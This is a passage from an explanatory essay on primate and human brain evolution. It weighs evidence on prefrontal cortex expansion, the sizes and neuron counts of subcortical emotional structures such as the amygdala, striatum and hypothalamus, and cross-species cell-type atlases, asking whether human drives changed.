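The extra space may be useful. Donahue and colleagues cite studies by Elston and others showing that primate prefrontal neurons have more elaborate branches and more points of contact with other cells than neurons in the basic sensory areas. A region might therefore process information in more complex ways without a larger share of the neurons. Neuron counts would not measure this complexity, and volume would measure it only roughly.

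Gabi and colleagues think that what mainly sets our prefrontal cortex apart is how many neurons it contains in total. If it holds 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and macaques, it has about 1.3 billion neurons in humans and less than 0.14 billion in macaques, a nearly tenfold difference with no change in proportion.

White matter, the tissue made up of long nerve fibres, raises the same dispute. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 brains from 11 primate species and found that humans differed from other primates more in prefrontal white matter than in prefrontal grey matter. In Donahue and colleagues' scans, the region in front of the corpus callosum held 12% of all white matter in humans, 7% in chimpanzees and 5% in macaques. Gabi and colleagues argue, however, that human prefrontal white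 matter has the volume expected for the number of cells in it. Even if there is an excess, its cause is uncertain. The fibres could be thicker or more branched, or more of them could come from elsewhere.

### What counts as the expected size?

The prefrontal cortex can take up a larger share in humans without being larger than expected. Whether it is larger than expected depends on what researchers compare it with and which species they use to calculate the expected size.

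Passingham and Smaers, in *Is the prefrontal cortex especially enlarged in the human brain?* (2014), compared the size of the prefrontal cortex with that of the primary visual cortex. They used only the two datasets with boundaries based on cell layers, one of which used a stand-in for the prefrontal cortex. The human prefrontal cortex was larger than expected from the trend in monkeys alone and from the trend in monkeys and apes together. In a separate comparison, the chimpanzee prefrontal cortex was larger than expected for a monkey with a cortex of the same size.

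Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, extended this work with statistical models that take account of how closely species are related. They estimated when the prefrontal cortex pulled ahead of other areas:

- Relative to the frontal motor areas, it expanded in the ancestors of all apes, about 30 to 19 million years ago.
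- Relative to the primary visual cortex, it expanded in the ancestors of great apes and humans, about 19 to 15 million years ago, and again later.
- Relative to other association areas, it expanded in the human lineage.

On these estimates, much of the unusual growth began long before there were humans.

Smaers and colleagues defend these comparisons on the grounds that the prefrontal cortex works on information other areas have already processed, so its size relative to those areas should matter. This is reasonable, but comparing it with the visual cortex exaggerates the difference because the visual cortex grew so slowly. In Donahue and colleagues' data, using the conservative boundary, the prefrontal cortex is 3.1 times the size of the primary visual cortex in chimpanzees and 7.5 times in humans. That ratio is 2.4 times as high in humans as in chimpanzees, while the prefrontal cortex's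 share of the whole cortex is only 1.2 times as high. Most of the difference in the ratio comes from the visual cortex, which makes up 5.6% of the whole cortex in chimpanzees and 2.7% in humans.

Comparing the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex avoids this problem, but the rest of the cortex includes the parietal and temporal association areas, which also expanded, so their growth can hide the growth of the prefrontal cortex. When Smaers and colleagues made this comparison, the human excess was clear in Brodmann's data (p = 0.007), but in the more recent dataset the excess in grey matter fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.061). They say that the recent dataset underestimates the human prefrontal cortex by design. Brodmann's dataset has better boundaries but fewer species, and the chimpanzee is its only great ape besides humans.

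Barton and Venditti analyzed five datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. The relative size of the frontal cortex also changed at an unremarkable rate on the evolutionary branch leading to humans, and faster on some other branches. Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved* describes an earlier study in which Semendeferi and colleagues scanned 10 humans, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys. They also found that the human frontal cortex was about as large as expected for a primate with a brain that size.

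Semendeferi's group measured the whole frontal cortex, including the slow-growing motor areas, so its result is compatible with unusual growth in the prefrontal part. Barton and Venditti's conclusion is harder to reconcile with such growth because it also covers specific frontal regions. Smaers and colleagues object that Barton and Venditti's prefrontal data used the corpus callosum as the boundary.

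Donahue and colleagues had only three species, so they could not settle whether humans have more prefrontal cortex than expected for the size of their cortex. They estimated a slope of 1.18 for the prefrontal cortex against the whole cortex, but they included human brains in the fit, so it cannot independently test whether humans depart from the trend. As a rough check, a line through their macaque and chimpanzee averages predicts about 120 cubic centimetres of prefrontal cortex for a cortex the size of ours, and the actual figure is 105. By this test, humans have a larger share of prefrontal cortex than chimpanzees, but no more than expected. Two species are a very weak baseline, however, and if great apes were already exceptional, including the chimpanzee would raise the line and hide any excess in humans.

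*Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) used scans to compare 21 brain regions and also found that several frontal, parietal and temporal regions take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* (2026) puts the prefrontal cortex at 22% of grey matter in humans and 15% in rhesus macaques. Because these figures are also shares, they do not show that the human prefrontal cortex is larger than allometry predicts. To settle that, researchers would need comparable prefrontal boundaries, based on cell layers, for many more species, especially apes.

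Even by the conservative boundary, the human prefrontal cortex is 4.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's, so this dispute matters less for the claim about cognition than for the claim that evolution merely enlarged a standard primate brain.

### Did the whole brain grow together?

In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington plotted the sizes of ten brain parts against total brain size in 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. Total brain size predicted the sizes of the parts very well, except for the regions that handle smell. They proposed that a shared programme of development makes brain parts grow together, an idea known as concerted evolution.

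Their explanation depends on timing. Before neurons form, the cells that will produce them multiply by dividing. If these cells double five times in an early-forming part of the brain and ten times in a late-forming part, lengthening the whole schedule by a fifth makes them double six and twelve times instead. The early part ends up twice as large as before and the late part four times as large, although both schedules lengthened by the same proportion. The cortex forms late. *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) reports that as brain size increases, the period in which neurons form lengthens faster in the cortex than in the structures below it, so larger brains have a higher ratio of cortex to subcortex.

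Differences between people support the idea of a common programme. As Chin and colleagues describe, Reardon and colleagues (2018) found that cortical proportions vary with brain size among humans in a pattern resembling the cortex's expansion in evolution. This is easier to explain if larger brains tend to follow the same pattern of growth than if evolution enlarged each association area for its own purpose.

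In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued that brains also change in a mosaic way, with natural selection enlarging some systems more than others. They found that, in many cases, structures that work together change size together, after accounting for changes in other parts of the brain. For example, selection for better eyesight could enlarge the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it visual signals without enlarging everything else to the same extent.

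Both patterns can be real. The brains in Finlay and Darlington's sample varied more than ten-thousand-fold in size, and on a graph with that range, a structure twice as large as predicted lies only slightly above the line, even though the difference could matter greatly to the animal. Barton can also defend mosaic evolution and deny that human frontal lobes are exceptional without contradiction, because he and Venditti think that networks spread across several regions evolve together, so the frontal lobes need not stand out alone.

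If concerted evolution alone had shaped the brain, selection for intelligence would have enlarged the emotional circuits too, though more slowly than the cortex. Mosaic evolution would also let selection enlarge or shrink the circuit for a particular drive. So even if a general programme explains most of the growth of the human cortex, the drives may still have changed.

### Why association areas connect differently

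The association cortex is also connected differently from the sensory areas. Sensory areas tend to pass signals along a series of stages, with feedback from later stages to earlier ones, whereas association areas form networks that span distant parts of the cortex and work in parallel.

In 2013, Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed an explanation called the tethering hypothesis. In small early mammals, sensory and motor areas covered much of the cortex and lay close together. Chemical gradients across the embryo's cortex and signals from the senses, relayed through the thalamus, guide how such areas develop and tether each one to a particular role. As the cortex expanded, much of the new tissue lay in the gaps between these areas, where both influences were weaker. Buckner and Krienen suggested that this tissue was no longer tied to the sensory pathways, so its areas connected with one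 another instead.

This would explain how a larger cortex could acquire a new kind of organisation without a separate genetic plan for each network. It is hard to test because nobody can watch an early mammal's cortex expand. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* (2024) tested it indirectly by comparing two parts of a network that helps people control their attention and actions. The part further from the sensory and motor systems had expanded more from macaques to humans (p = 0.039), and its pattern of connections was less similar in the two species (p = 0.002).

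Both results fit the hypothesis, but they depend on matching human cortex to macaque cortex. A poor match could make an area look both greatly expanded and unlike its supposed counterpart. Neither result shows that weaker gradients or sensory signals caused the change.

Parts of the cortex that lost their direct ties to the senses may have kept their connections to the emotional circuits. *Comparing the Limbic–Frontal Connectome across the Primate Order* (2026) traced the fibres between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex in lemurs, monkeys, apes and humans. The fibres reached the front of the prefrontal cortex along a similar route in all of them, however much the frontal lobe had expanded. This is evidence of a conserved layout, though the strength of the connections could still differ.

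Some of the cortex most closely tied to emotion seems to have grown about as much as the cortex as a whole. *Homology of neocortical areas in rats and primates* (2022) compared maps of macaque and human cortex and concluded that the simpler, less clearly layered "limbic" types cover a similar share of the surface in both species, while the types with well-developed layers expanded. The comparison was by eye, so it would miss small changes. But if the limbic types kept their share, they must have grown nearly tenfold, as the whole surface did.

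Other regions with a role in emotion grew faster than the brain as a whole. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* (2024) found the largest expansion from chimpanzees to humans in the orbitofrontal cortex, and a large one in the insula, which helps to represent the state of the body. Scans of the orbitofrontal cortex are prone to error, and Donahue and colleagues lost some of the signal there in both chimpanzees and macaques. The insula's expansion is less doubtful, because *The uniqueness of the human brain* also cites a comparison of cell layers in which its front part was six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The growth of the human cortex therefore included areas that could affect what people feel and want, as well as areas that deal with planning and reasoning.

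## Whether the subcortical structures kept their size

The subcortical structures grew in the human lineage too. The human amygdala is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the human striatum more than twice as large. So these structures can have kept their size only relative to what one would expect in a primate with a brain like ours. The amygdala as a whole seems to be about as large as expected, as does the septum, a group of nuclei near the midline where Olds and Milner's rats worked for stimulation. The striatum is smaller than expected, and the parts of the amygdala changed by very different amounts. Few such comparisons exist for the hypothalamus and the PAG, although the claim about motivation depends most on these two structures.

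### Human and chimpanzee volumes

Most of the evidence comes from Barger and colleagues, who combined new measurements with older ones. To measure a structure, a researcher cuts a preserved brain into thin slices, stains the cells, outlines the structure on slices at regular intervals and lays a grid of points over each outline. The number of points inside an outline gives its area, and the sum of the areas multiplied by the distance between the outlined slices gives the volume.

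The team used two datasets. Its own ape dataset covers humans and seven species of ape, often with several animals per species. The other, which the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his colleagues published in the 1980s, covers humans, three ape species and 22 monkey species, with one value for each species. The volumes below are in cubic centimetres for one side of the brain. The chimpanzee figures from the ape dataset are averages of five animals.

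| Structure | Dataset | Chimpanzee | Human | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole amygdala | Stephan's | 0.71 | 2.64 | 3.7 |
| Centromedial group of the amygdala | Stephan's | 0.19 | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Septal nuclei | Stephan's | 0.43 | 1.31 | 3.1 |
| Hippocampus | Stephan's | 1.89 | 5.14 | 2.7 |
| Striatum | Stephan's | 6.12 | 14.35 | 2.3 |
| Lateral nucleus of the amygdala | Ape | 0.128 | 0.551 | 4.3 |
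| Basal nucleus of the amygdala | Ape | 0.193 | 0.452 | 2.3 |
| Central nucleus of the amygdala | Ape | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.8 |

In the amygdala, the lateral nucleus receives most of the signals from the cortex. It is 4.3 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, close to the 4.5-fold difference in the prefrontal cortex. The central nucleus, which sends the amygdala's main output to the hypothalamus and brainstem, is no larger in humans. One would expect this if a growing cortex sent more information to an old emotional circuit whose output changed little.

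The human figures for the nuclei all come from one brain. The five chimpanzees' central nuclei ranged from 0.024 to 0.065 cubic centimetres, so measuring a second human brain could easily change the ratio.

Stephan's centromedial group, which includes the central nucleus, the medial nucleus and some of their neighbours, is 3.5 times as large in humans. If both datasets are right, the rest of the group must have grown a good deal. Stimulating the medial amygdala can produce rage in cats, so this growth may include tissue that helps drive emotional behaviour.

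The datasets sometimes give different volumes for the same structure in the same species, so small differences between the ratios mean little. Stephan's gorilla had an amygdala of 1.38 cubic centimetres, but the three gorillas in the ape dataset had amygdalas of 0.65 to 0.87. The human striatum measured 14.3 cubic centimetres in Stephan's data, and 9.6 and 12.2 in the two people in the ape dataset.

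### Actual and predicted volumes

Barger and colleagues tested whether the human structures are unusual for our brain size by fitting an allometric line to the other species and using it to predict each structure's volume in humans. They measured brain size as the volume of the cerebral hemispheres, including the thalamus and hypothalamus, minus the structure being tested, so that they would not compare it partly with itself. For the subcortical structures, they called a human value significant if it fell outside the range that should contain 95% of new values.

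They report that the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, is 50% larger in humans than predicted for an ape with hemispheres the size of ours, and that the lateral nucleus is 37% larger. But they divided each difference by the actual volume, not the predicted volume. The human hippocampus measured 5.2 cubic centimetres and the prediction was about 2.6, so it is twice as large as predicted. The lateral nucleus is about 1.6 times as large as predicted.

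The next table gives each human volume as a percentage of the predicted volume. A dagger marks the significant results.

| Structure | Predicted from other apes | Predicted from monkeys and apes |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 200% † | 85% |
| Whole amygdala | 108% | 125% |
| Lateral nucleus | 159% † | – |
| Basal nucleus | 77% † | – |
| Central nucleus | 24% † | – |
| Centromedial group | – | 110% |
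| Septal nuclei | – | 123% |
| Striatum | 79% | 65% † |

The human hippocampus is twice as large as expected from the trend among apes, but slightly smaller than expected from the trend among monkeys and apes together. Among apes, doubling the size of the hemispheres enlarges the hippocampus by about 32% (a slope of 0.40). Among monkeys and apes together, the same doubling enlarges it by about 68% (a slope of 0.75). Human hemispheres are far larger than any ape's, so the two trends give very different predictions for humans. The team found a similar excess using only the three apes in Stephan's data, so its method of measurement probably doesn't explain the result. But the ape trend for the hippocampus is based on six species, two of them gibbons, which is too few to support such a long extrapolation well. The hippocampus is also best known for its part in memory, so even a real doubling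 would be weak evidence about drives.

The striatum is the only structure that was significantly smaller in humans than monkeys and apes would predict. The predicted volume was about 22 cubic centimetres, and the human volume of 14.3 is just below the expected range, which starts at about 16. The striatum was also well below its predicted size in chimpanzees and gorillas, though within the range. It may therefore have started to become smaller relative to the hemispheres before our ancestors split from the other great apes. These measurements also combine the nucleus accumbens, which belongs to the SEEKING system, with much larger parts of the striatum that control movement, so the accumbens could have changed differently.

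The human amygdala and septal nuclei were somewhat larger than predicted but stayed within the expected range. The septal nuclei were close to the upper limit, at 1.31 cubic centimetres against 1.38. Since Stephan's data contain only one human value, a larger sample could show that the human septum is unusually large.

The same study used brain scans of ten humans and 17 apes to examine the size of the frontal cortex. In humans, the dorsal part, which mainly serves planning and movement, was 22% smaller than predicted. The orbital part, which is more closely tied to emotion, was 12% larger than predicted, but 20% smaller when the researchers left out orangutans, whose orbital cortex is unusually small. Barger and colleagues use the dorsal result to argue that evolution did not reduce the emotional structures in particular. The result gives this argument some support, but their dorsal region,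 like Semendeferi's earlier measurements of the frontal cortex, included the slow-growing motor areas.

### Neurons in the amygdala

Neuron counts give a firmer basis for the amygdala because they include more people. Barger, Stefanacci and colleagues, in *Neuronal Populations in the Basolateral Nuclei of the Amygdala Are Differentially Increased* (2012), examined 35 brains, from 11 humans, 18 great apes, three gibbons and three macaques. These are the average counts, in millions:

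| Species | Whole amygdala | Lateral nucleus | Basal nucleus | Central nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| Chimpanzee | 12.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.44 |
| Bonobo | 12.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.31 |
| Gorilla | 11.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.42 |
| Orangutan | 14.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.50 |

The human amygdala has over three times the volume of a great ape's but about the same number of neurons. The human cortex, by contrast, has nearly twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or orangutan's. These neuron counts are some of the best support for the view that evolution added to the cortex and changed the emotional structures much less.

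Still, the human amygdala differs from an ape's in more than the spacing of its cells. The lateral nucleus contains 59% more neurons than the researchers predicted for a primate with as many amygdala neurons as we have (here they divided the difference by the predicted number). It holds about a third of the amygdala's neurons in humans, compared with a quarter in chimpanzees, and has replaced the basal nucleus as the part with the most neurons.

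The neuron counts also support the finding that the central nucleus did not grow, since the human count falls between those of bonobos and gorillas. But they cast doubt on how far it fell behind. Its volume was only a quarter of what was predicted, whereas its neuron count was just 12% below the prediction, and even that figure is uncertain because the regression line used for the prediction was not statistically significant. The single human brain may have had a small central nucleus.

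What fills the extra volume is uncertain. Barger and colleagues suggest that it may be the tissue between the cell bodies, which contains the neurons' branches and the contacts between them. If so, each neuron in the human amygdala may combine signals from more sources than a neuron in an ape's amygdala does.

The amygdala has kept roughly the same share of the brain across very different mammals. Within it, the parts that communicate with the cortex have come to take up a larger share, and much of that shift is older than our species. These parts, the lateral, basal and accessory basal nuclei, together make up 28% of the amygdala in rats, 62% in macaques and 69% in humans, according to *Multispecies characterization of immature neurons in the mammalian amygdala reveals their expansion*.

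### The hypothalamus, thalamus and brainstem

Most comparative studies reveal little about the hypothalamus because they measure it together with its neighbours. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* divides the brain into 12 parts in a dataset of 376 mammal species. One part is the diencephalon, which contains both the thalamus and the hypothalamus, and another is the midbrain, which contains the PAG. A growing thalamus could hide a shrinking hypothalamus in such data. Researchers also still depend on Stephan's work. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, a 2026 analysis, takes its primate volumes from his group.

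*Quantitative changes in the fundamental structural pattern of the diencephalon among primates* (1979) measured the hypothalamus separately in 10 insect-eating mammals, 12 prosimians (lemurs and similar primates), and 15 monkeys and apes, including humans. The hypothalamus grew in primates, but it takes up a smaller share of the diencephalon than in the insect-eaters. Its growth was fastest early in primate evolution and always small compared with that of the thalamus. These results suggest that the hypothalamus changed slowly in size, but they do not establish whether the human hypothalamus is larger or smaller than expected for an ape with our brain size.

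Armstrong (1986), in *Enlarged limbic structures in the human brain*, studied the medial mamillary body, a part of the hypothalamus, in 27 primate species and found that it is as large in humans as expected from brain size. But the mamillary body is mainly associated with memory, so we can learn little from this result about the cells that drive hunger, attack or parental care.

In the same study, the anterior nuclei of the thalamus, which connect to the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, were larger in humans than predicted. Armstrong (1980), in *A quantitative comparison of the hominoid thalamus*, had compared two of these limbic nuclei in humans and apes. The two nuclei take up a similar share of the thalamus in humans and apes, but in humans their neurons are more densely packed than those of most other thalamic nuclei, so humans have many more of these neurons. Armstrong called the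 study preliminary. CARTA's *Limbic Thalamic Nuclei Size* ranks this increase in neurons among the largest in the thalamus, but describes its functional significance as unknown.

Finlay and Darlington's *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* provides the broadest evidence on the brainstem. It reported that the size of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, also closely fit total brain size. But a structure's total size can hide changes in single nuclei. *Phylogenetic reduction of the magnocellular red nucleus in primates and inter-subject variability* reported that the large-celled part of the red nucleus, a movement centre in the midbrain, shrank relative to the brain in the ancestors of apes and humans, while the small-celled part showed no clear shift. The PAG could also have changed in one column but not another, and a measurement of the whole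 midbrain would not reveal it.

### What volume can reveal about function

The choice of comparison matters as much for these structures as for the prefrontal cortex. Stephan's group compared each human structure with the size expected in an insect-eating mammal of the same body weight. By that standard, the human striatum is 16 times as large as expected, the septal nuclei 4.5 times and the centromedial amygdala 2.4 times. But the striatum is smaller than expected for a primate with hemispheres as large as ours. Stephan's figures partly reflect how large human brains are relative to our bodies, so Barger and colleagues prefer to compare structures with the hemispheres.

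Comparing structures with the hemispheres is better for finding out which ones grew unusually, but it is less obviously right for judging drives. The hemispheres are largely cortex, and there is no clear reason why a circuit that makes an animal eat when its energy runs low should grow whenever the cortex does. Such a circuit might work just as well if it grew less than the cortex.

Amygdala size seems to be related to social behaviour. Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have more of the amygdala tissue that connects with the cortex, and people with larger social networks tend to have larger amygdalas. These are correlations, and the direction of cause is uncertain because experience might also affect amygdala volume. London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, have a larger rear part of the hippocampus and a smaller front part, but no difference in total volume,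 so measuring only the whole hippocampus would miss these differences.

Changes in small groups of neurons are harder to detect from these volumes. The central nucleus makes up about 2% of the human amygdala, so if it doubled, the whole amygdala would grow by only about 2%, far less than the normal variation between people. The patch of hypothalamus that triggers attacks in mice is also tiny, and a change in its receptors or inputs could make an animal much quicker to attack without a detectable change in volume.

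## Cell types and chemistry compared across species

Researchers measure gene activity in single cells to look for changes that volume does not reveal, such as a new kind of neuron or a new receptor. Below the cortex, they find largely the same broad families of neurons in mice, monkeys and humans. But many of the finer types do not match, and some matching cells differ in their chemistry.

### How researchers define and match cell types

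Nearly all of an animal's cells contain the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. The cell copies those genes into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes it is using. To study the human brain, researchers usually start with frozen tissue from donated brains. They break open the cells, collect the nuclei and enclose each nucleus in a tiny droplet with a chemical barcode that labels its RNA. They then sequence the RNA and count how many copies from each gene came from each nucleus.

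Software then groups nuclei with similar counts into clusters, and researchers treat each cluster as a possible cell type. Any count of a region's cell types therefore depends on how finely the software divides the cells. In *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity* (2023), Herb, Glover and colleagues sorted neurons from the hypothalamus of three men at 15 levels of detail. They got six clusters at the coarsest level and 369 at the finest, and judged the division into 108 clusters the most stable.

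To match human and mouse neuron types, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, started with 18,279 genes that have counterparts in both species. They selected 1,404 whose activity varied widely between cells in both. A neural network compressed each neuron's gene activity into a shorter list of numbers, placing similar cells from the two species close together. The team averaged these numbers within each cluster and calculated the correlation, r, between every human cluster and every mouse cluster.

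To stop one cluster from matching too many others, they adjusted the correlations:

adjusted r = r − (best r − r)

Here "best r" is the highest correlation that the cluster has with any cluster in the other species. The team kept pairs with an adjusted r above 0.7. If a human cluster's best r is 0.90, a mouse cluster with a correlation of 0.85 gets an adjusted r of 0.80 and can still count as a match, but one with a correlation of 0.75 gets 0.60 and is excluded.

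The team trained the network for longer than usual to mix human and mouse cells more thoroughly, which makes the species look more alike. Leaving out genes that only one species has does the same. A threshold higher than 0.7 would make them look less alike. The percentage of matching types is therefore only a rough measure of conservation.

Even a perfect match would show only that the cells use similar genes, not which other cells they connect to, when they fire, or how their firing affects behaviour. According to GeekWire, one of the biggest open questions about maps of cell types is how they will line up with maps of connections and activity. Researchers can't switch on chosen neurons with light in healthy people, as they do in mice, so they usually infer what a human cell type does from its mouse counterpart.

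### The hypothalamus in humans and mice

Tadross and colleagues built their human map, HYPOMAP, from 433,369 nuclei. They came from 11 people, three of whom were donors to an earlier project on the whole brain. For the mouse, the team used its own earlier atlas, *HypoMap* (2022). At the finest level of detail, the comparison of neurons came out as follows:

| | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons compared | 165,815 | 219,030 |
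| Clusters of neurons | 413 | 320 |
| Clusters with no match in the other species | 131 (32%) | 70 (22%) |

Tadross and colleagues describe conservation as generally high, and attribute some of the missing matches to differences in the two atlases' coverage of the hypothalamus. But both atlases sampled the middle of the hypothalamus well, and 30 of the 91 human clusters there (33%) still had no match in mice. *From identity to function* (2025), a review by members of the same team, takes this as evidence that the human hypothalamus differs in organisation and function.

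The evidence for a difference in function is weak. A cluster without a match could be a new type of neuron, but it could also be an old type whose gene activity has changed, or one that the software divided more finely in humans. The sample can also affect the number of clusters. For example, the mouse atlas has 5,244 neurons that make AgRP, a peptide that increases hunger, and divides them into five clusters, while the human atlas has only 373, all in one cluster. Tadross and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean mice have more kinds of AgRP neuron.

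The comparison also leaves out every species between mice and humans. A cluster labeled "human-specific" might exist in all primates, or the ancestors of mice might have lost it. Without data from apes, the comparison can't show what changed in the human hypothalamus while the human cortex was growing.

The cell types are easiest to interpret for appetite. Some neurons in the hypothalamus make POMC, a protein that they cut into peptides, some of which reduce appetite. In mice, separate groups of POMC neurons detect leptin, a hormone from body fat, and GLP-1, the gut hormone that the weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates. In humans, the main group of POMC neurons has active genes for both the leptin and GLP-1 receptors. Mouse POMC neurons also have active genes for cholecystokinin and bombesin receptors, which were not detected in the human cells.

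Yet the drive to eat seems much the same. Disrupting the genes in this pathway causes severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates. Tadross and colleagues analysed genetic data from 419,692 people and found that rare damaging variants in the gene for POMC, and in the gene for a receptor that responds to its products, were associated with differences in body mass index. So there is evidence that the circuit regulates eating in humans as well as mice, even though some of the signals that reach its cells have changed.

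This supports the idea that humans kept an old drive, at least for hunger. It also shows that two species can have matching cells that respond to different signals. If the same has happened in the circuits for attack or parental care, the human circuits could have kept their basic cell types but become easier or harder to activate.

Much less is known about those circuits in humans. The human ventromedial hypothalamus contains 23 clusters at the finest level. The oestrogen receptor gene is active there, and many attack neurons in mice carry this receptor. Nobody has shown whether the human cells can trigger an attack. Elsewhere in the human hypothalamus, Tadross and colleagues found a cluster of probable vasopressin neurons in which the oxytocin gene was also active. In mice, different cells express these marker genes. The difference might affect LUST or CARE, but the RNA data can't establish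 whether it does.

RNA counts are also better evidence that a gene is active than that it is inactive. One receptor gene, *NPY2R*, was nearly absent from the human nuclei but showed up clearly when the team measured RNA in slices of hypothalamus. Some of the other receptors that seem to be missing in humans could be present too. The 11 donors were too few to compare male and female brains properly, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in sexual or parental behaviour.

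### How the human hypothalamus develops

Herb and colleagues studied 241,096 cells from fetal and adult hypothalamus. The fetal samples ran from about the sixth to the 25th week of pregnancy. They detected activity in the POMC gene by week 10, the genes for oxytocin and vasopressin by week 16, and the AgRP gene by week 18. Human neurons therefore start to take on these chemical identities before a baby has gone hungry or met another person. This is consistent with inborn drives, although an active gene does not show that the circuit already works.

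Herb and colleagues also found that neurons are extensively conserved between humans and mice, with some differences in gene activity. This agrees with HYPOMAP, but the two studies are probably not independent, because both seem to include the same three adult donors.

A 2025 study in the journal *Developmental Cell* compared how the hypothalamus develops in several species. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it found that mammals share the mechanisms that lay out the hypothalamus and give rise to its neurons, but that developing human neurons differ in four ways:

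- One subtype of neuron is more common in humans.
- Human neurons show more activity in genes for neuromodulation, the use of chemicals that adjust how other neurons respond.
- The neurons that control hormones have a different distribution.
- The dopamine neurons of the hypothalamus use a different mix of chemicals.

The academy suggests that these differences may have contributed to changes in reward learning, motivated behaviour, growth and the response to stress. This is an interpretation, since gene activity in developing neurons does not show how an adult behaves. If it is right, humans kept the basic plan of the hypothalamus, but some of its effects on motivation changed.

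### The midbrain, amygdala and striatum

The preprint *Spatial patterning of transcriptional and regulatory programs in the primate subcortex* (Dan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain below the neocortex in marmosets, monkeys whose brains weigh about eight grams. The researchers sorted 678,917 cell nuclei from four animals into 1,737 clusters, then compared these with human and mouse atlases. Of 382 human neuron clusters, 114 had a clear counterpart in both marmosets and mice.

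The other 268 are not necessarily new in humans. The marmoset atlas leaves out the neocortex, so human types found only there could not have had a match. The human atlas also sampled many deep structures thinly, which makes rare types hard to identify.

Among the 114 clusters shared by the three species, gene activity was most similar in a group called "Splatter", which contains many small populations of neurons, largely from the hypothalamus, thalamus, midbrain and lower brainstem. This is some of the best cell-type evidence that deep circuits changed little. However, the comparison covers only clusters with a clear match across species, so it would miss any deep cell type that had changed too much to be matched.

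A region can also change by gaining cells of an old type. Primates have many more inhibitory neurons in the thalamus than rodents do. Dan and colleagues found that these neurons resemble cells in the mouse superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain. They think the extra thalamic neurons come from a population originating outside the thalamus and its neighbours. If so, a major change in the primate thalamus came largely from cells moving and multiplying, so counting new cell types would miss much of it.

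In the amygdala, the team found nine groups of excitatory neurons that correspond to human amygdala neurons. Finer clusters divide the lateral nucleus from top to bottom, side to side and front to back. This nucleus gained an unusually large number of neurons in humans, but finding out whether it also gained new neuron types would require an equally detailed human map.

The evidence for the striatum comes from more species. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), which covers the striatum and the structures that work with it, reports that humans, macaques, marmosets and mice share the major classes of neurons. These include the medium spiny neurons, which carry the striatum's output. Primates have larger and more specialised populations of some other neurons, including interneurons, which connect to nearby cells.

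*Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) compared humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets with bats, ferrets and mice. The primates had fewer neurons per supporting cell, which the researchers attribute to neurons being more spread out in larger brains. A less common kind of spiny neuron also made up a larger share of the total in primates. The bat had two previously undescribed kinds of interneuron, so primates are not the only mammals with unusual cell types.

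Some interneurons in the striatum that were thought to be new in primates may be related to an older cell type also found in mice. *The development and evolution of inhibitory neurons in primate cerebrum* (2022) found that macaques and mice share nearly all the early classes of inhibitory neurons, but treated interneurons that express the gene *TAC3* as an exception that evolved later. *Interneuron diversity in the human dorsal striatum* (Garma, Harder and colleagues, 2023) found important similarities between the human *TAC3* cells and a known group of mouse interneurons, which also express the gene. Whether the primate cells count as a new type depends partly on how different cells must be before researchers name them separately.

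### Dopamine in the human striatum

The human striatum is smaller than expected from other primates, but its chemistry has changed considerably. Sousa and colleagues (2017) compared gene activity in the brains of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. They found more genes with distinctively human activity levels in the striatum than in any other region they examined, according to *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026). Genes for enzymes that make dopamine were more active in humans. The human striatum also had more interneurons containing tyrosine hydroxylase, one of those enzymes, than that of other African apes.

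Raghanti and colleagues (2018) reported more dopamine and less acetylcholine in the striatum of humans than in that of other apes and monkeys. They suggested that this balance made our ancestors more sensitive to social cues and more inclined to cooperate. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* favours a more cognitive explanation, because dopamine also contributes to working memory, flexible thinking and language. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) describes Fred Previc's idea, which links the rise in dopamine to the heat stress of long-distance hunting about two million years ago.

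The measurements alone do not establish any of these explanations. Researchers cannot tell from enzymes and nerve fibres in preserved tissue how much dopamine a living brain releases, or when. Tyrosine hydroxylase carries out only one step in making dopamine, so a cell that contains it may not release any. Even if humans do release more dopamine in the striatum, it might make them more eager to pursue rewards, quicker to learn from them, or more ready to move. Greater eagerness would be a change in motivation, but humans could learn faster without any change in their drives.

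Still, these findings are a bigger problem for the claim about motivation than the differences between the human and mouse hypothalamus, because they come from comparing humans with other apes. Some of the chemistry in a subcortical structure central to SEEKING changed after our ancestors split from those of other apes. The claim can still hold if the change mainly affected learning, but nobody has shown that it did.

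### Do new drives need new cell types?

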